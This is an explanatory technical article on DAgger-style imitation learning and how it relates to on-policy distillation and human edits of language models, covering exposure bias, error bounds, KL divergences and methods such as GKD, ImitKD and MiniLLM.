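# On-policy distillation and human edits as DAgger-style correction of language models

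## What problem does DAgger solve, and what does it look like in text?

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is a method for training a machine to imitate an expert. The machine acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation the machine reached, and the machine trains on those answers. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced the method and tested it on two video games and a handwriting task.

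Two ways of training language models look a lot like DAgger. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a text, a teacher model gives probabilities for the next word at each point in it, and the student trains to match them. In the other, people revise drafts that a model wrote, and developers train on the revisions. Neither is exactly DAgger, and which parts of DAgger carry over depends on the problem it was meant to solve. That problem is easiest to see in driving.

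### Straying from the middle of the road

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in each state. A *state* is all the information the policy uses to choose an action, which for a self-driving car might be the current camera image and the speed. The simplest way to get a policy from an expert is *behaviour cloning*, which is supervised training on the expert's recorded states and actions. For example, we could record a good driver and train a network to predict the driver's steering angle at each moment from the camera image.

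In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained ALVINN, a small network, to steer a converted Chevy van using about five minutes of a person's driving. He also recognised that the recordings contain no examples of returning to the centre of the road, because a competent driver stays there. When the van eventually strays a little, the camera image is unlike anything in training, so the network's steering becomes unreliable. A steering error then takes the van further from the centre, where the images are even less like the training data. This is *state drift*, the growing difference between the states a learner reaches and those in its training data. Statisticians call it covariate shift, and researchers who work on text call it exposure bias.

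Pomerleau simulated the missing states. Software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to six degrees off course, and a simple steering model was used to calculate how to bring it back. This method relies on the known geometry of the camera and the road, which has no equivalent in a paragraph of text. Invented errors also may not resemble the ones a learner makes.

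Larger networks and datasets have not solved the problem. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) started a behaviour-cloned planner near the edge of the road; it steered too little and drifted off. A planner that had trained on its own driving slowed down and turned back into the lane. They also trained one network design three ways and scored each version in a simulator built from real street scenes. Behaviour cloning scored 18.6, DAgger 30.1, and a DAgger variant in which the learner drives every car in the scene 33.2. Their expert was a separate model that had access to the exact positions of all vehicles. They use "DAgger" and "on-policy distillation" for the same procedure.

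### Text as a series of decisions

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, describe this as a sequential decision problem. The model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and the next token is the action, which is added to the end of the text to form the next state. When the model is responding to a user, the state is the prompt plus the *prefix*, the part of the response already written. If the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the prefix is "The capital of Australia is", the available actions include "Canberra" and "Sydney", and the model must continue the answer from whichever token it picks.

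In these terms, ordinary language-model training is behaviour cloning. At every position in a human-written text, the model predicts the next token from the true text up to that point. This is called *teacher forcing*, though it involves no teacher model. Arora and colleagues show that its loss equals a behaviour-cloning loss up to a constant, so minimising either gives the same model. When the model is used, it continues from its own words instead of the true text.

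Text is easier to work with than driving in some respects. Adding a token has exactly one outcome, so anyone who has the prompt and the prefix can reconstruct the learner's state exactly and show it to a labeller at any time, without a simulator or a safety driver. This is less true for an agent that calls tools, because the tools' outputs become part of the state and may differ on a second run. Text is harder in another respect, because a token stays in the prefix once the model has written it. Even after the model recovers from "Sydney", the word is still in its prefix, so the model doesn't return to a familiar state as a van does when it gets back in its lane.

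Ross and colleagues tested a small case of this in their original experiments. The learner read handwritten words letter by letter from images, with its guess at the previous letter as an extra input. A classifier that read each letter in isolation got 82% of characters right. Adding the previous letter, and always supplying the correct one in training, raised that to 83.6%. DAgger, which trains on the learner's own guesses, reached 85.5%. The gain is modest, and Ross and colleagues point out that only a small part of the input depended on the learner's earlier choices. When a language model writes a long answer, nearly all of its input depends on its own earlier choices.

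### How much drift can cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the damage from cloning can get. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the cloned policy π departs from the expert π* with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. Writing J for the expected total cost of a run, the bound is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

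The bound contains T² because a mistake puts the learner in a state outside its training data, where nothing guarantees sensible behaviour. In the worst case, the learner incurs the maximum loss of 1 at that step and every later one, so a mistake at the first step can add T to the total loss, while one at the last step can add only 1. Multiplying the loss from a mistake at each step by its probability ε and summing over all steps gives εT(T+1)/2, which is never more than T²ε.

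Take ε = 0.01 and T = 50. If each mistake added one unit of cost and didn't affect later steps, the expected extra cost would be Tε, or 0.5. The bound is 25, out of a possible 50. Most tasks will fall well below that, but Ross and colleagues note that cost does grow with T² on some problems. In one example, which they take from Kääriäinen, the learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. For the same ε and T, their formula gives about 9.4 expected mistakes, nearly nineteen times the 0.5 expected if mistakes didn't affect later steps.

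Arora and colleagues apply the result to text and bound a language model's accumulated excess loss between Tε and T²ε. In the example, that range runs from 0.5 to 25, so we can't tell from the theory alone whether drift is a minor or a serious problem for any particular model.

### The DAgger loop

Collecting more expert recordings does little for drift, since the new recordings contain the same safe states as the old ones. DAgger changes where the states come from:

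1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy trains on the recorded states and actions. So far this is plain behaviour cloning.
2. The current policy performs the task for T steps, as many times as the budget allows, and the trainers keep every state it visits.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those states.
4. The trainers add these new pairs of state and expert action to all the pairs from earlier rounds.
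5. A new policy trains on the whole collection, and the loop returns to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the trainers keep the policy that does best on a validation test. The learner's action in step 2 only determines the next state, and the data records the expert's answer instead.

In the general version, the learner and expert share control during step 2. At each moment the expert acts with probability β and the learner with probability 1 − β, and β shrinks over the rounds. The expert acts more often early on because early policies are poor and reach states that a better policy will never see, so labels there are partly wasted. Ross and colleagues start with β = 1, which amounts to step 1 above, and then either set β to zero at once or cut it by a fixed factor each round. Their theory requires only that the average of β over the rounds go to zero.

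The first game was Super Tux Kart, played on a track that floats in space. A human supplied the correct joystick position for each game image. Cloning did not improve as the human drove more laps, because the laps were all similar. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 labelled images per round, the kart no longer fell off the track.

The gap in the expert recordings was easier to see in Super Mario Bros. The expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and it always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The cloned player therefore had no data on being pressed against an obstacle, and it stayed stuck when that happened. DAgger's learner got stuck in the same places early on, but the expert labeled those positions and the learner learned to get out. Mixing helped slightly. Mario travelled an average distance of 3,030 per stage when β was halved each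 round, against 2,980 when the expert handed over control all at once, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. Ross and colleagues suspect that without the expert's occasional help, the early rounds filled up with near-identical images of Mario stuck in one spot. Cutting β by only a tenth each round slowed learning considerably.

Keeping the old data also matters because a policy trained on only the latest round could fix its newest mistakes but bring back earlier ones. DAgger's theoretical guarantee depends on the old data too. Each retraining picks the policy that would have done best over all the rounds so far, which online-learning theorists call "follow the leader". Under fairly standard conditions on the loss, the policies' average shortfall against the best single policy in hindsight shrinks to zero over more rounds. So at least one policy in the sequence must do nearly as well, in the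 states it produces itself, as the best available policy does on the pooled data.

### When mistakes can be repaired

DAgger's guarantee replaces one factor of T with a new quantity, u:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The formula comes from taking a run in which the expert chooses every action and handing the steps over to the learner one at a time, from the beginning. A handover adds to the cost only if the learner disagrees with the expert at that step, which happens with probability ε on average, and then it adds at most u. The T handovers therefore add at most uTε to the expected cost.

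With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, and ignoring the constant, u = 2 gives a bound of 1 on the extra cost, compared with 25 for cloning. But u can be as large as T. If one slip ruins everything that follows, u = 50 and DAgger's bound is also 25. People often shorten the result to "from T² to T", as *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) does in its introduction. This shorthand leaves out a condition, which is that the expert can repair the learner's mistakes at little extra cost. Driving mostly meets this condition, and the kart game meets it by design because it puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track. The hard cases that theorists construct contain a bad state that even the expert can't leave, and labels collected there are useless.

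In text, later words can correct some mistakes but not others. After "The capital of Australia is Sydney", a good writer can continue "or so many people assume; it is in fact Canberra", which is slightly clumsy but correct. If a program reads only the first city in the reply, no continuation helps. Nor can an agent unsend an email by generating more text.

ε also means different things in the two formulas. For cloning, it is the error rate in the expert's states. For DAgger, it is the error rate that the best available policy can achieve across the messier, more varied states that the successive learners visited. A small model may copy an expert well on tidy inputs but badly on the messy ones it produces itself. If ε were 0.03 in those states, the DAgger figure for u = 2 would be 3, which is still far below 25. But the improvement depends on the learner having the capacity to learn the corrections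 and on the expert being able to give them.

### Matching a whole distribution

A human expert's label is usually a single action. A teacher model can supply a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the student then needs a measure of how far its own probabilities are from the teacher's. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions. Write P(c) for the teacher's probability of token c after a given prefix and Q(c) for the student's. In the notation of Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, the *forward KL* takes the log of the ratio between the two and averages it over the teacher's tokens:

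KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / Q(c)]

The *reverse KL* turns the ratio over and averages over the student's tokens:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(c) log [Q(c) / P(c)]

Forward KL is large when the student gives very little probability to a token that is likely under the teacher, while reverse KL is large when the student gives high probability to a token that is very unlikely under the teacher. Suppose the teacher splits its probability almost evenly between two good tokens and gives a third, nonsensical one 0.0001. One student puts 98% on the first good token and nearly all the rest on the second. Another puts 45% on each good token and 10% on the nonsensical one. In natural logarithms, both students have a reverse KL of about 0.60, but their forward KLs are about 1.28 and 0.10. Training on forward KL therefore strongly favours the second student, which covers both good tokens but produces nonsense a tenth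 of the time, while training on reverse KL favours neither. Small students often cannot match the teacher everywhere, so the direction of the KL determines which kinds of errors they learn to make.

Both formulas compare two distributions after a given prefix, and either direction can be used whether the prefix comes from a book, the teacher or the student. Agarwal and colleagues' method, generalized knowledge distillation, has separate settings for the divergence and the source of the prefix.

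### Who produced the states, and who produced the labels

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by an AI company, has a good comparison from chess. A novice who watches a grandmaster's games sees excellent moves, in positions the novice will rarely reach. A novice whose own moves get a grade, from blunder to brilliant, learns about positions that do come up. The expertise is the same in both cases and the positions differ. One can also hold the positions fixed and change the expert. That gives two questions to ask of any training example, who produced the state and who produced the label, and four combinations:

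| | A human produced the label | A model produced the label |
|---|---|---|
| **The learner did not produce the state** | Fine-tuning on answers that people wrote | Matching a teacher's token probabilities on a fixed set of texts |
| **The learner produced the state** | A person's edit of the model's own draft | Matching a teacher's token probabilities on text the student wrote |

The bottom row deals with state drift. The columns differ only in whose judgement the learner copies. Ross and colleagues worked in both bottom cells, with a human expert for the kart and a planning program for Mario. Under their theorem, the learner will come close to the expert's performance whether the expert is a person or a program. Rowe and colleagues trained their driving planner, which belongs at the bottom right, without using any human trajectory as a target.

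Real data can belong to more than one row. One example, at the bottom left, is *Improving While Deployed* (November 2026), a driving study that uses 11,162 segments from Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai in which a driver or safety tester intervened while a driving model had control. The model brought the car to the point of intervention, so that state is the learner's. As the human steers, the states that follow increasingly result from the human's driving. This kind of correction is a *takeover*. The expert continues from the learner's unfinished work, whereas DAgger's expert would label single steps and leave the learner in control. The longer a takeover runs, the less it covers the states the learner would have reached by itself.

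## Do language models drift enough to need correction?

The cloning bound allows anything from no accumulation of errors to quadratic growth, so only measurement can show how badly a language model drifts. Two early studies used text from the same collection of Wikipedia articles but reached opposite conclusions.

### Two early measurements

If drift harms a language model, the model should write better when it continues a person's text than when it continues its own. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They trained a 16-layer transformer and gave it the first 20 words of an article, followed by a prefix of 20 to 60 words from either the same article or the model itself. The model then wrote 20 more words. They divided the score after real prefixes by the score after the model's prefixes, so a ratio above 1 means that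 the model's own text did some harm. On five standard measures of quality and diversity, the ratio never rose above 1.008. For 60-word prefixes, human raters gave the continuations a quality score of 3.61 out of 5 after real text and 3.59 after the model's.

Shuffling the words of the real prefix did more damage, with a ratio of up to 1.10, but the damage shrank as the model generated more text. He et al. called this self-recovery and concluded that people may have overestimated exposure bias.

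In a test closer to imitation learning, they also trained a 4-layer transformer on the output of a large one, which served as the expert, and measured how far apart the two models' next-word probabilities were. The gap was at most 3% wider on the small model's prefixes than on the expert's, but almost 90% wider on shuffled prefixes.

Arora and colleagues measured the same kind of gap over longer texts. The learner was the smallest GPT-2, and the expert was a GPT-2 fine-tuned on the Wikipedia articles. The learner extended 50-token prompts to a total of up to 512 tokens. The researchers summed the KL divergence between the two models along the learner's text and compared it with the total predicted from the learner's error rate on the expert's text. The sum was 61% higher than predicted when the learner always picked the most likely token, 39% higher with ordinary sampling, and 25% higher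 with a more random form of sampling. The accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length.

The usual test, perplexity, can miss this. It measures how well a model predicts the next token of human text. Its correlation with the error per step was 0.9997, but its correlation with the error on the learner's own text was only 0.40.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. He and colleagues studied short passages, though they report similar results with 100-word prefixes. Their small model had trained on its expert's output, while GPT-2 had never trained on the output of its fine-tuned version. Always picking the most likely token also produces text that the model would rarely sample, such as one repeated sentence about a naval blockade, so some of that 61% comes from the decoding rule. Neither group could check whether drift made an answer wrong, because an open-ended continuation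 has no right answer. He and colleagues point out that a model whose output didn't depend on its prefix at all would pass their test.

### What log loss changes

Language models are trained to minimise log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct next token. A text's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so minimising this loss also maximises the probability of whole recorded texts. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) used this in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* to show that cloning can avoid quadratic growth in error.

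They measure the distance between learner and expert with the squared Hellinger distance, which here compares the probabilities P and Q that the two give to each complete text y:

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))²

It is 0 when the two always agree and 2 when they never produce the same text. Let Π be the set of policies the learner could end up with and |Π| their number, and suppose the expert is one of them. After training on n expert texts, with probability at least 1 − δ, D² is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, a bound in which the length T does not appear.

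The next step turns distance into cost. Suppose the expert always makes the same choice in a given state, and consider the chance that learner and expert disagree anywhere in a run. Until they first disagree, they pass through the same states, so this chance is the same whichever of them is in control. A run with no disagreement has no extra cost, and a run with one has at most R, the largest total cost possible. This gives

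J(π) ≤ J(π*) + 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 expert texts, δ = 0.01, and a task that the learner either passes or fails (R = 1), the learner fails at most 1.5 percentage points more often than the expert, whether the texts have 50 tokens or 50,000. Real networks have far more than a million possible settings, but similar results hold with other measures of complexity.

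The result assumes that the learner can represent the expert exactly and that the total penalty for errors stays bounded as texts get longer, as it does when a maths answer is marked only right or wrong. If every token can add a penalty of 1, then R = T and the bound grows in proportion to length, which is still better than T². The result also assumes that the learner uses the same parameters at every position, as transformers do. Otherwise log |Π| grows with T, and DAgger can regain its advantage.

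These results are consistent with the older T²ε bound, which takes the error rate ε as given. A learner that gets 1% of tokens wrong may go wrong in up to half of its 50-token runs, whatever loss it trained on. Foster and colleagues instead ask how much data it takes to make errors rare. The older analysis assumed a loss that only counts wrong choices at each step. With that loss, the guarantee on ε improves with more texts but not with longer ones, so the guarantee on a whole run gets worse as T increases. Training with log loss directly limits the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert anywhere in the run.

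Human writers rarely continue a sentence the same way twice. When the expert varies like this, the extra cost falls more slowly, as 1/√n instead of 1/n, but it still doesn't depend on length if the total cost is bounded. Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on their guarantees for every set of policies.

In their experiments, the shortfall stayed roughly flat as runs got longer for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. But it rose with length on a small language task that required closing nested brackets in the right order. They attribute the rise to longer strings needing a more complex expert, which is harder for the learner to represent.

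### When the learner cannot match the expert

A small model copying a large one usually can't represent it exactly. No model copying people can represent them exactly either, because their writing depends on memories and perceptions that are not in the text. Theorists call this *misspecification*. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that misspecification makes error depend on the length of the text again.

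Suppose the best policy the learner can represent has a squared distance of d from the expert. For texts of T tokens, ordinary next-token training can settle on a policy with a squared distance of about dT, up to the point where it fails almost completely. Ignoring constants, if d = 0.001, that squared distance is 0.05 for texts of 50 tokens and 1 for texts of 1,000.

Log loss penalizes rare failures heavily. A model might match the expert on 999 texts out of 1,000 but give tiny probabilities to the tokens of the last one. Its loss on that text adds up over every token, so it grows with length. If the texts are long enough, training will favor a model that is mediocre on all 1,000.

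Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that every method built from per-step losses has some case in which its distance from the expert is about T times the best possible. These methods include some interactive ones, such as Forward, a predecessor of DAgger that trains a separate policy for each step. But the best possible distance in their example is 2^−T, so even T times that is tiny for long texts. The result for ordinary log loss is more worrying in practice. A method that compares the probabilities of whole texts would avoid the growth with length, but it requires far too much computation.

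Training on the student's own text doesn't always solve the problem either. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) gives an example with two candidate policies. The good one handles a certain state badly but hardly ever reaches it, while the bad one reaches it often. If the bad policy generates the first batch of training data, the good one scores worse on it, and training keeps the bad one. The paper's remedy is to give less weight to states that a candidate would rarely reach itself. The paper also proves that a suitable algorithm can do as well with the teacher's text as with the student's, if the teacher supplies its full probabilities.

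A capacity gap can't be the whole explanation, because on-policy distillation often beats training on the teacher's text even when teacher and student have the same architecture. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest that the reason is noise in the teacher. If a good expert's choice is replaced by a random one with probability η at each step, the chance that a text of T tokens contains no replacements is (1 − η)^T. With η = 0.01 and T = 1,000, that is about one text in 23,000. They prove that the number of texts behavior cloning needs to match the clean expert grows exponentially with T. If the student writes the text and the noisy expert only labels it, a bad label doesn't affect the states that follow. The number of runs needed then grows at most as T², provided the student knows what the noise looks like.

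Their experiments support this. On-policy training did much better than cloning on adding 31 numbers with a teacher that was wrong a fifth of the time, and on school maths problems with a teacher that sampled very erratically. With clean teachers, the two methods performed similarly.

### Recent models on long outputs

A model drifts only if its earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. Long tasks go wrong even without drift. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. If the probability is 0.999, it has an even chance of completing 693.

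In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of a model's earlier mistakes from the effect of a long history. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, an open model, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but more than half of its runs contained a mistake within 15 turns. The researchers then changed the earlier totals in the history. When all of them were correct, models with over 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong totals the researchers inserted, the less accurate the next addition became, even though they scored it relative to the previous total, whether or not that total was correct. This effect was no smaller in larger models.

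Qwen3 models that reason before each answer didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts and rewards success. Another is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh. If the first explanation is right, these models are evidence that training on a learner's own states works, since they have already had a lot of it. The difficulty of each step also matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models from the same family kept a written counter that went up by one at each step, and the count stayed correct.

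An error in a model's reasoning can lead to a wrong answer. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers inserted errors into the reasoning of models with 7 to 671 billion parameters. All the models corrected some errors, but all except DeepSeek-R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. In similar tests in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models fixed the inserted error without prompting in 27% of continuations. In the rest, they either reached the right answer without mentioning the error or carried it through to a wrong one.

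Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student that had already trained on its teacher's solutions. They compared the student's next-token probabilities after its own reasoning with those after the teacher's, and the difference grew as the reasoning got longer. This is consistent with drift, but two correct solutions to a problem can also diverge as they go on, so the measure can't separate harmful drift from harmless variation. The teacher's own predictions diverged in the same way, which raises doubts about the teacher's labels.

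### Where correction should help

Language models do drift, but to varying degrees. Correction looks most useful when the learner can't fully copy the expert, the output is long, and mistakes can be fixed.

Foster and colleagues give a two-step example of how a capacity gap can favour DAgger. The expert's first move follows a complicated pattern, but the second step offers an easy way to repair a wrong first move. A cloner has to learn the pattern, while a DAgger learner can get the first move wrong and learn the repair, which takes only a few runs. The gap can also be too large. Song and Zheng describe research on distillation during pretraining in which, for a fixed student and training budget, using a better teacher helped the student up to a point and then made it worse.

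Drift can grow more in long outputs, but the benefit of correction depends on where the mistakes occur. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) gives a bound that splits exposure bias into contributions from single tokens. Each token's weight depends on how much harm results if the student is forced to write it at that point and the teacher writes everything else. This weight is close to a per-token version of u, the harm from a single wrong action in DAgger's guarantee. Early mistakes may be especially harmful. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), errors in the first reasoning step did disproportionate damage in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models. A label that prevents a bad first step may therefore help more than many labels on later text.

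The mistakes probably also need to be the learner's own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that training on invented errors didn't teach models to correct the ones they actually made, even when the invented set covered the plausible mistakes. Invented errors had worked for Pomerleau's van. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) instead started training from the model's own failed attempts. The researchers tested models by having them continue wrong answers to 131 maths problems, cut off at between 10% and 90% of their length. Models trained on failed attempts recovered better from the misleading early reasoning. Their training covered the states that DAgger would collect, but no expert labelled them.

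## How does a teacher model label text the student wrote?

On-policy distillation supplies the expert labels a model lacks when it trains only on its own failed attempts. In 2023, Agarwal and colleagues described a general version called generalized knowledge distillation (GKD). Other methods differ from it mainly in how much of the teacher's output they use and how they use it to update the student.

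### One training step

GKD needs a teacher, a student and a set of prompts. The student must already write passable answers, so developers first fine-tune it on recorded texts. A training step then has four parts:

1. With probability λ, the student writes a response to each prompt in a small batch. Otherwise the batch comes from a fixed dataset of responses by people or by the teacher.
2. The teacher runs once over each prompt and response. It writes nothing, but at every position it outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary, given the text up to that point.
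3. The trainer computes the student's probabilities at the same positions, measures the gap between the two distributions with a divergence such as forward or reverse KL, and averages the gaps over the response.
4. A gradient step changes the student's parameters to make this average smaller.

The teacher can process all positions of a finished text in parallel, whereas writing the same text would take one run per token. This keeps labelling fairly fast even when the teacher is much larger than the student.

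Write P for the teacher, Q for the student, D for the divergence, x for the prompt and y for a response of L tokens. The average gap on one response is

G(x, y) = (1/L) Σₙ D( P(· | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁), Q(· | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁) )

and GKD minimises

(1 − λ) · (mean of G over responses in the dataset) + λ · (mean of G over responses the student writes)

The weight λ is the *student-data fraction*. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary distillation on fixed texts, and setting λ = 1 means the student writes every training text.

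In step 4, the trainer treats the text as fixed data. Changing the student's parameters changes both its probabilities after each prefix and which prefixes it will write in future. GKD's gradient omits the effect on future prefixes, and Agarwal and colleagues say this omission makes training stable and efficient. DAgger likewise treats the states it has collected as fixed.

### Scoring a single token

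Suppose the student has written "The capital of Australia is", and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The teacher gives "Canberra" 0.90, "the" 0.09 and "Sydney" 0.01. The student gives them 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. In natural logarithms,

forward KL = 0.90 ln(0.90/0.50) + 0.09 ln(0.09/0.10) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.40) ≈ 0.48

reverse KL = 0.50 ln(0.50/0.90) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.09) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.01) ≈ 1.19

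The reverse KL is larger because "Sydney", the student's worst mistake, counts with the student's weight of 0.40 instead of the teacher's 0.01.

Some recipes save memory by scoring only the token the student wrote. If that token was "Sydney", the penalty is ln(0.40/0.01), or about 3.69. If it was "Canberra", the penalty is −0.59, which is a reward. Averaged over the student's choices, the penalty is again 1.19, so the shortcut is right on average, but it is noisy, with a standard deviation of about 2.05.

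The methods also move probability to different places. A model computes a score, or *logit*, for each token and then converts the scores into probabilities. The table shows how a gradient step of size 1 would change each logit:

| Next token | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Only the sampled token, "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | +0.40 | +0.89 | +1.84 |
| "the" | −0.01 | +0.11 | +0.37 |
| "Sydney" | −0.39 | −1.00 | −2.21 |

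Forward KL changes each logit by the teacher's probability minus the student's. Training on the sampled token alone teaches the student that "Sydney" was a bad choice, but not which token would have been better. Song and Zheng explain that the other logits then rise in proportion to the probabilities the student already gives them. Here, the logit for "the" rises even though the student already gives it slightly too much probability. If the student had given "Canberra" a probability of only 0.001, penalising "Sydney" would raise the logit for "Canberra" by about 0.004, while forward KL would raise it by about 0.90.

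Thinking Machines gives an example of these penalties on a real response to a question about how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan. The answer is zero because they melt, but a 4-billion-parameter student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher, a 235-billion-parameter model that solves the problem, gave high penalties to tokens that began misleading phrases. The wrong final answer got no penalty because it was predictable from the text before it. Each label therefore applies to a token given the text before it, and a low penalty doesn't mean that the text is correct.

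### An earlier method and a sibling

*Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning* (Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues, 2020) had already applied DAgger's idea to translation and summarisation. Its method, ImitKD, compresses a large transformer into a small recurrent network that generates text up to 14 times faster.

An initial experiment tested whether the teacher could help after the student's mistakes. On German-to-English translation, the transformer teacher scored 33.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, and the recurrent student scored 28.6. When the student began each translation and the teacher finished it, the score was 31.4, which closed a little over half of the gap. DAgger's guarantee requires an expert that can repair mistakes in this way.

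ImitKD starts by training the student mostly on texts from a fixed dataset, then gradually replaces them with texts the student wrote. The teacher labels each next token with either its most likely choice or its whole distribution over possible tokens. Students trained this way scored 1.4 to 4.8 points higher than students trained without a teacher on BLEU or on ROUGE, a similar measure for summaries.

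MiniLLM appeared in the same month as GKD and takes the opposite view on whether to ignore future prefixes. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, minimise the reverse KL between the two models' distributions over whole responses. Their gradient includes the effect of each token on everything the student writes afterwards. The score for token t is a sum over the rest of the response:

Rₜ = Σ log [ P(yₛ | x, y₁…yₛ₋₁) / Q(yₛ | x, y₁…yₛ₋₁) ], for s from t to the end

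If "Sydney" leads the student to write several sentences that the teacher rates as unlikely, their low scores also lower the score for "Sydney". This reflects a token's consequences more faithfully, but it caused problems in training. The scores varied a lot from sample to sample. The summed score tends to be lower for longer responses, so the student learned to write nothing. Small students also produced degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that the teacher scored highly.

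Gu and colleagues added a remedy for each problem. To reduce the noise, they computed the immediate part of each score exactly over the whole vocabulary. They divided the later part by the length of the remaining text. They also drew each token of the training responses from a mixture with 20% weight on the teacher's distribution and 80% on the student's.

This last remedy is very close to DAgger's shared control, with β fixed at 0.2, so few training texts are purely the student's. A 50-token response has a 0.8⁵⁰ chance, or about one in 70,000, of coming entirely from the student's part of the mixture. Gu and colleagues reweight the tokens to correct for this, but only approximately, because the exact weights would bring the noise back.

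### How far the DAgger comparison holds

The comparison is closest for forward KL. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, derive the gradient of each divergence after a fixed prefix. For forward KL it is

−Σ P(c) ∇ log Q(c)

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the student's parameters. Ordinary supervised training has the same average gradient if token c appears as the correct answer a fraction P(c) of the time. Forward KL on student-written prefixes is therefore DAgger's supervised step with *soft labels*, which give a probability for every action instead of naming a single one. For the Australian example, the label is "90% Canberra, 9% the, 1% Sydney".

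For reverse KL the gradient is

Σ Q(c) [log Q(c) − log P(c)] ∇ log Q(c)

This has the form of a standard reinforcement-learning update, in which the learner tries an action, receives a reward, and makes the action more or less likely accordingly. The reward here is log P(c) − log Q(c), which is positive when the teacher gives the token more probability than the student does. Unlike DAgger's expert, which supplies the correct action, the teacher scores the token the student chose.

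How different this is from DAgger depends on the implementation. If the trainer computes reverse KL over the whole vocabulary, the student still receives the teacher's full distribution, as it does with forward KL. Thinking Machines uses only the sampled token, so its teacher just scores the token the student chose. But it also sets the discount factor to zero, so a token's score doesn't depend on the text that follows. This is closer to DAgger, which trains on each state separately, than to ordinary reinforcement learning, which counts later consequences, as MiniLLM does. Thinking Machines reports that counting later tokens didn't improve performance.

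Most recipes also leave out two parts of DAgger, the pooling of old data and the mixing of expert and learner:

| Method | Who writes the training text | What the expert provides | Keeps old learner text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | The learner, sharing control with the expert early on | The right action | Yes, all of it |
| ImitKD | The student, plus a shrinking share of dataset texts | The top token or the full distribution | No |
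| GKD | The student for a share λ of batches, otherwise a dataset | The full distribution | No |
| MiniLLM | Student and teacher together, token by token | The full distribution | No |
| Thinking Machines' version | The student | The probability of the student's token | No |

DAgger retrains on all the data it has collected, so each round takes more compute than the one before. To avoid this, Lin and colleagues have the student take one gradient step on each fresh batch and then discard the batch. They point out that this is a form of online gradient descent, which has guarantees comparable to those of DAgger's follow-the-leader rule when the loss is suitably convex. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so neither guarantee strictly applies to a language model. Still, a student that takes small steps from its current parameters is less likely to suddenly forget earlier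 corrections than one retrained from scratch on the latest batch.

Fine-tuning the student before distillation has much of the same effect as expert mixing, because without it the teacher would be labelling the nonsense that an untrained student writes.

Distillation researchers tend to treat text from an earlier version of the student as a defect. Song and Zheng call it stale, and note that when the teacher relabels it, the states still come from the older student. DAgger, however, deliberately keeps such states. A little staleness also seems harmless, since Lin and colleagues generated the student's texts in bulk once every two to eight steps and saw no loss in final quality.

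### The first GKD experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested GKD on T5, a family of models Google had released several years earlier. The tasks were one-sentence summaries of news articles (XSum), English-to-German translation (WMT) and school maths problems (GSM8K). The teacher had about 3 billion parameters and the students had 77 million, 250 million and 800 million. All of them began with supervised fine-tuning on the task.

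Training on the student's own text improved the starting model more than the usual distillation methods did, which were supervised training on the teacher's outputs and matching its probabilities on fixed texts. Averaged over student sizes, the improvement was 2.1 times as large on summaries, 1.7 times as large on translation and 1.9 times as large on maths.

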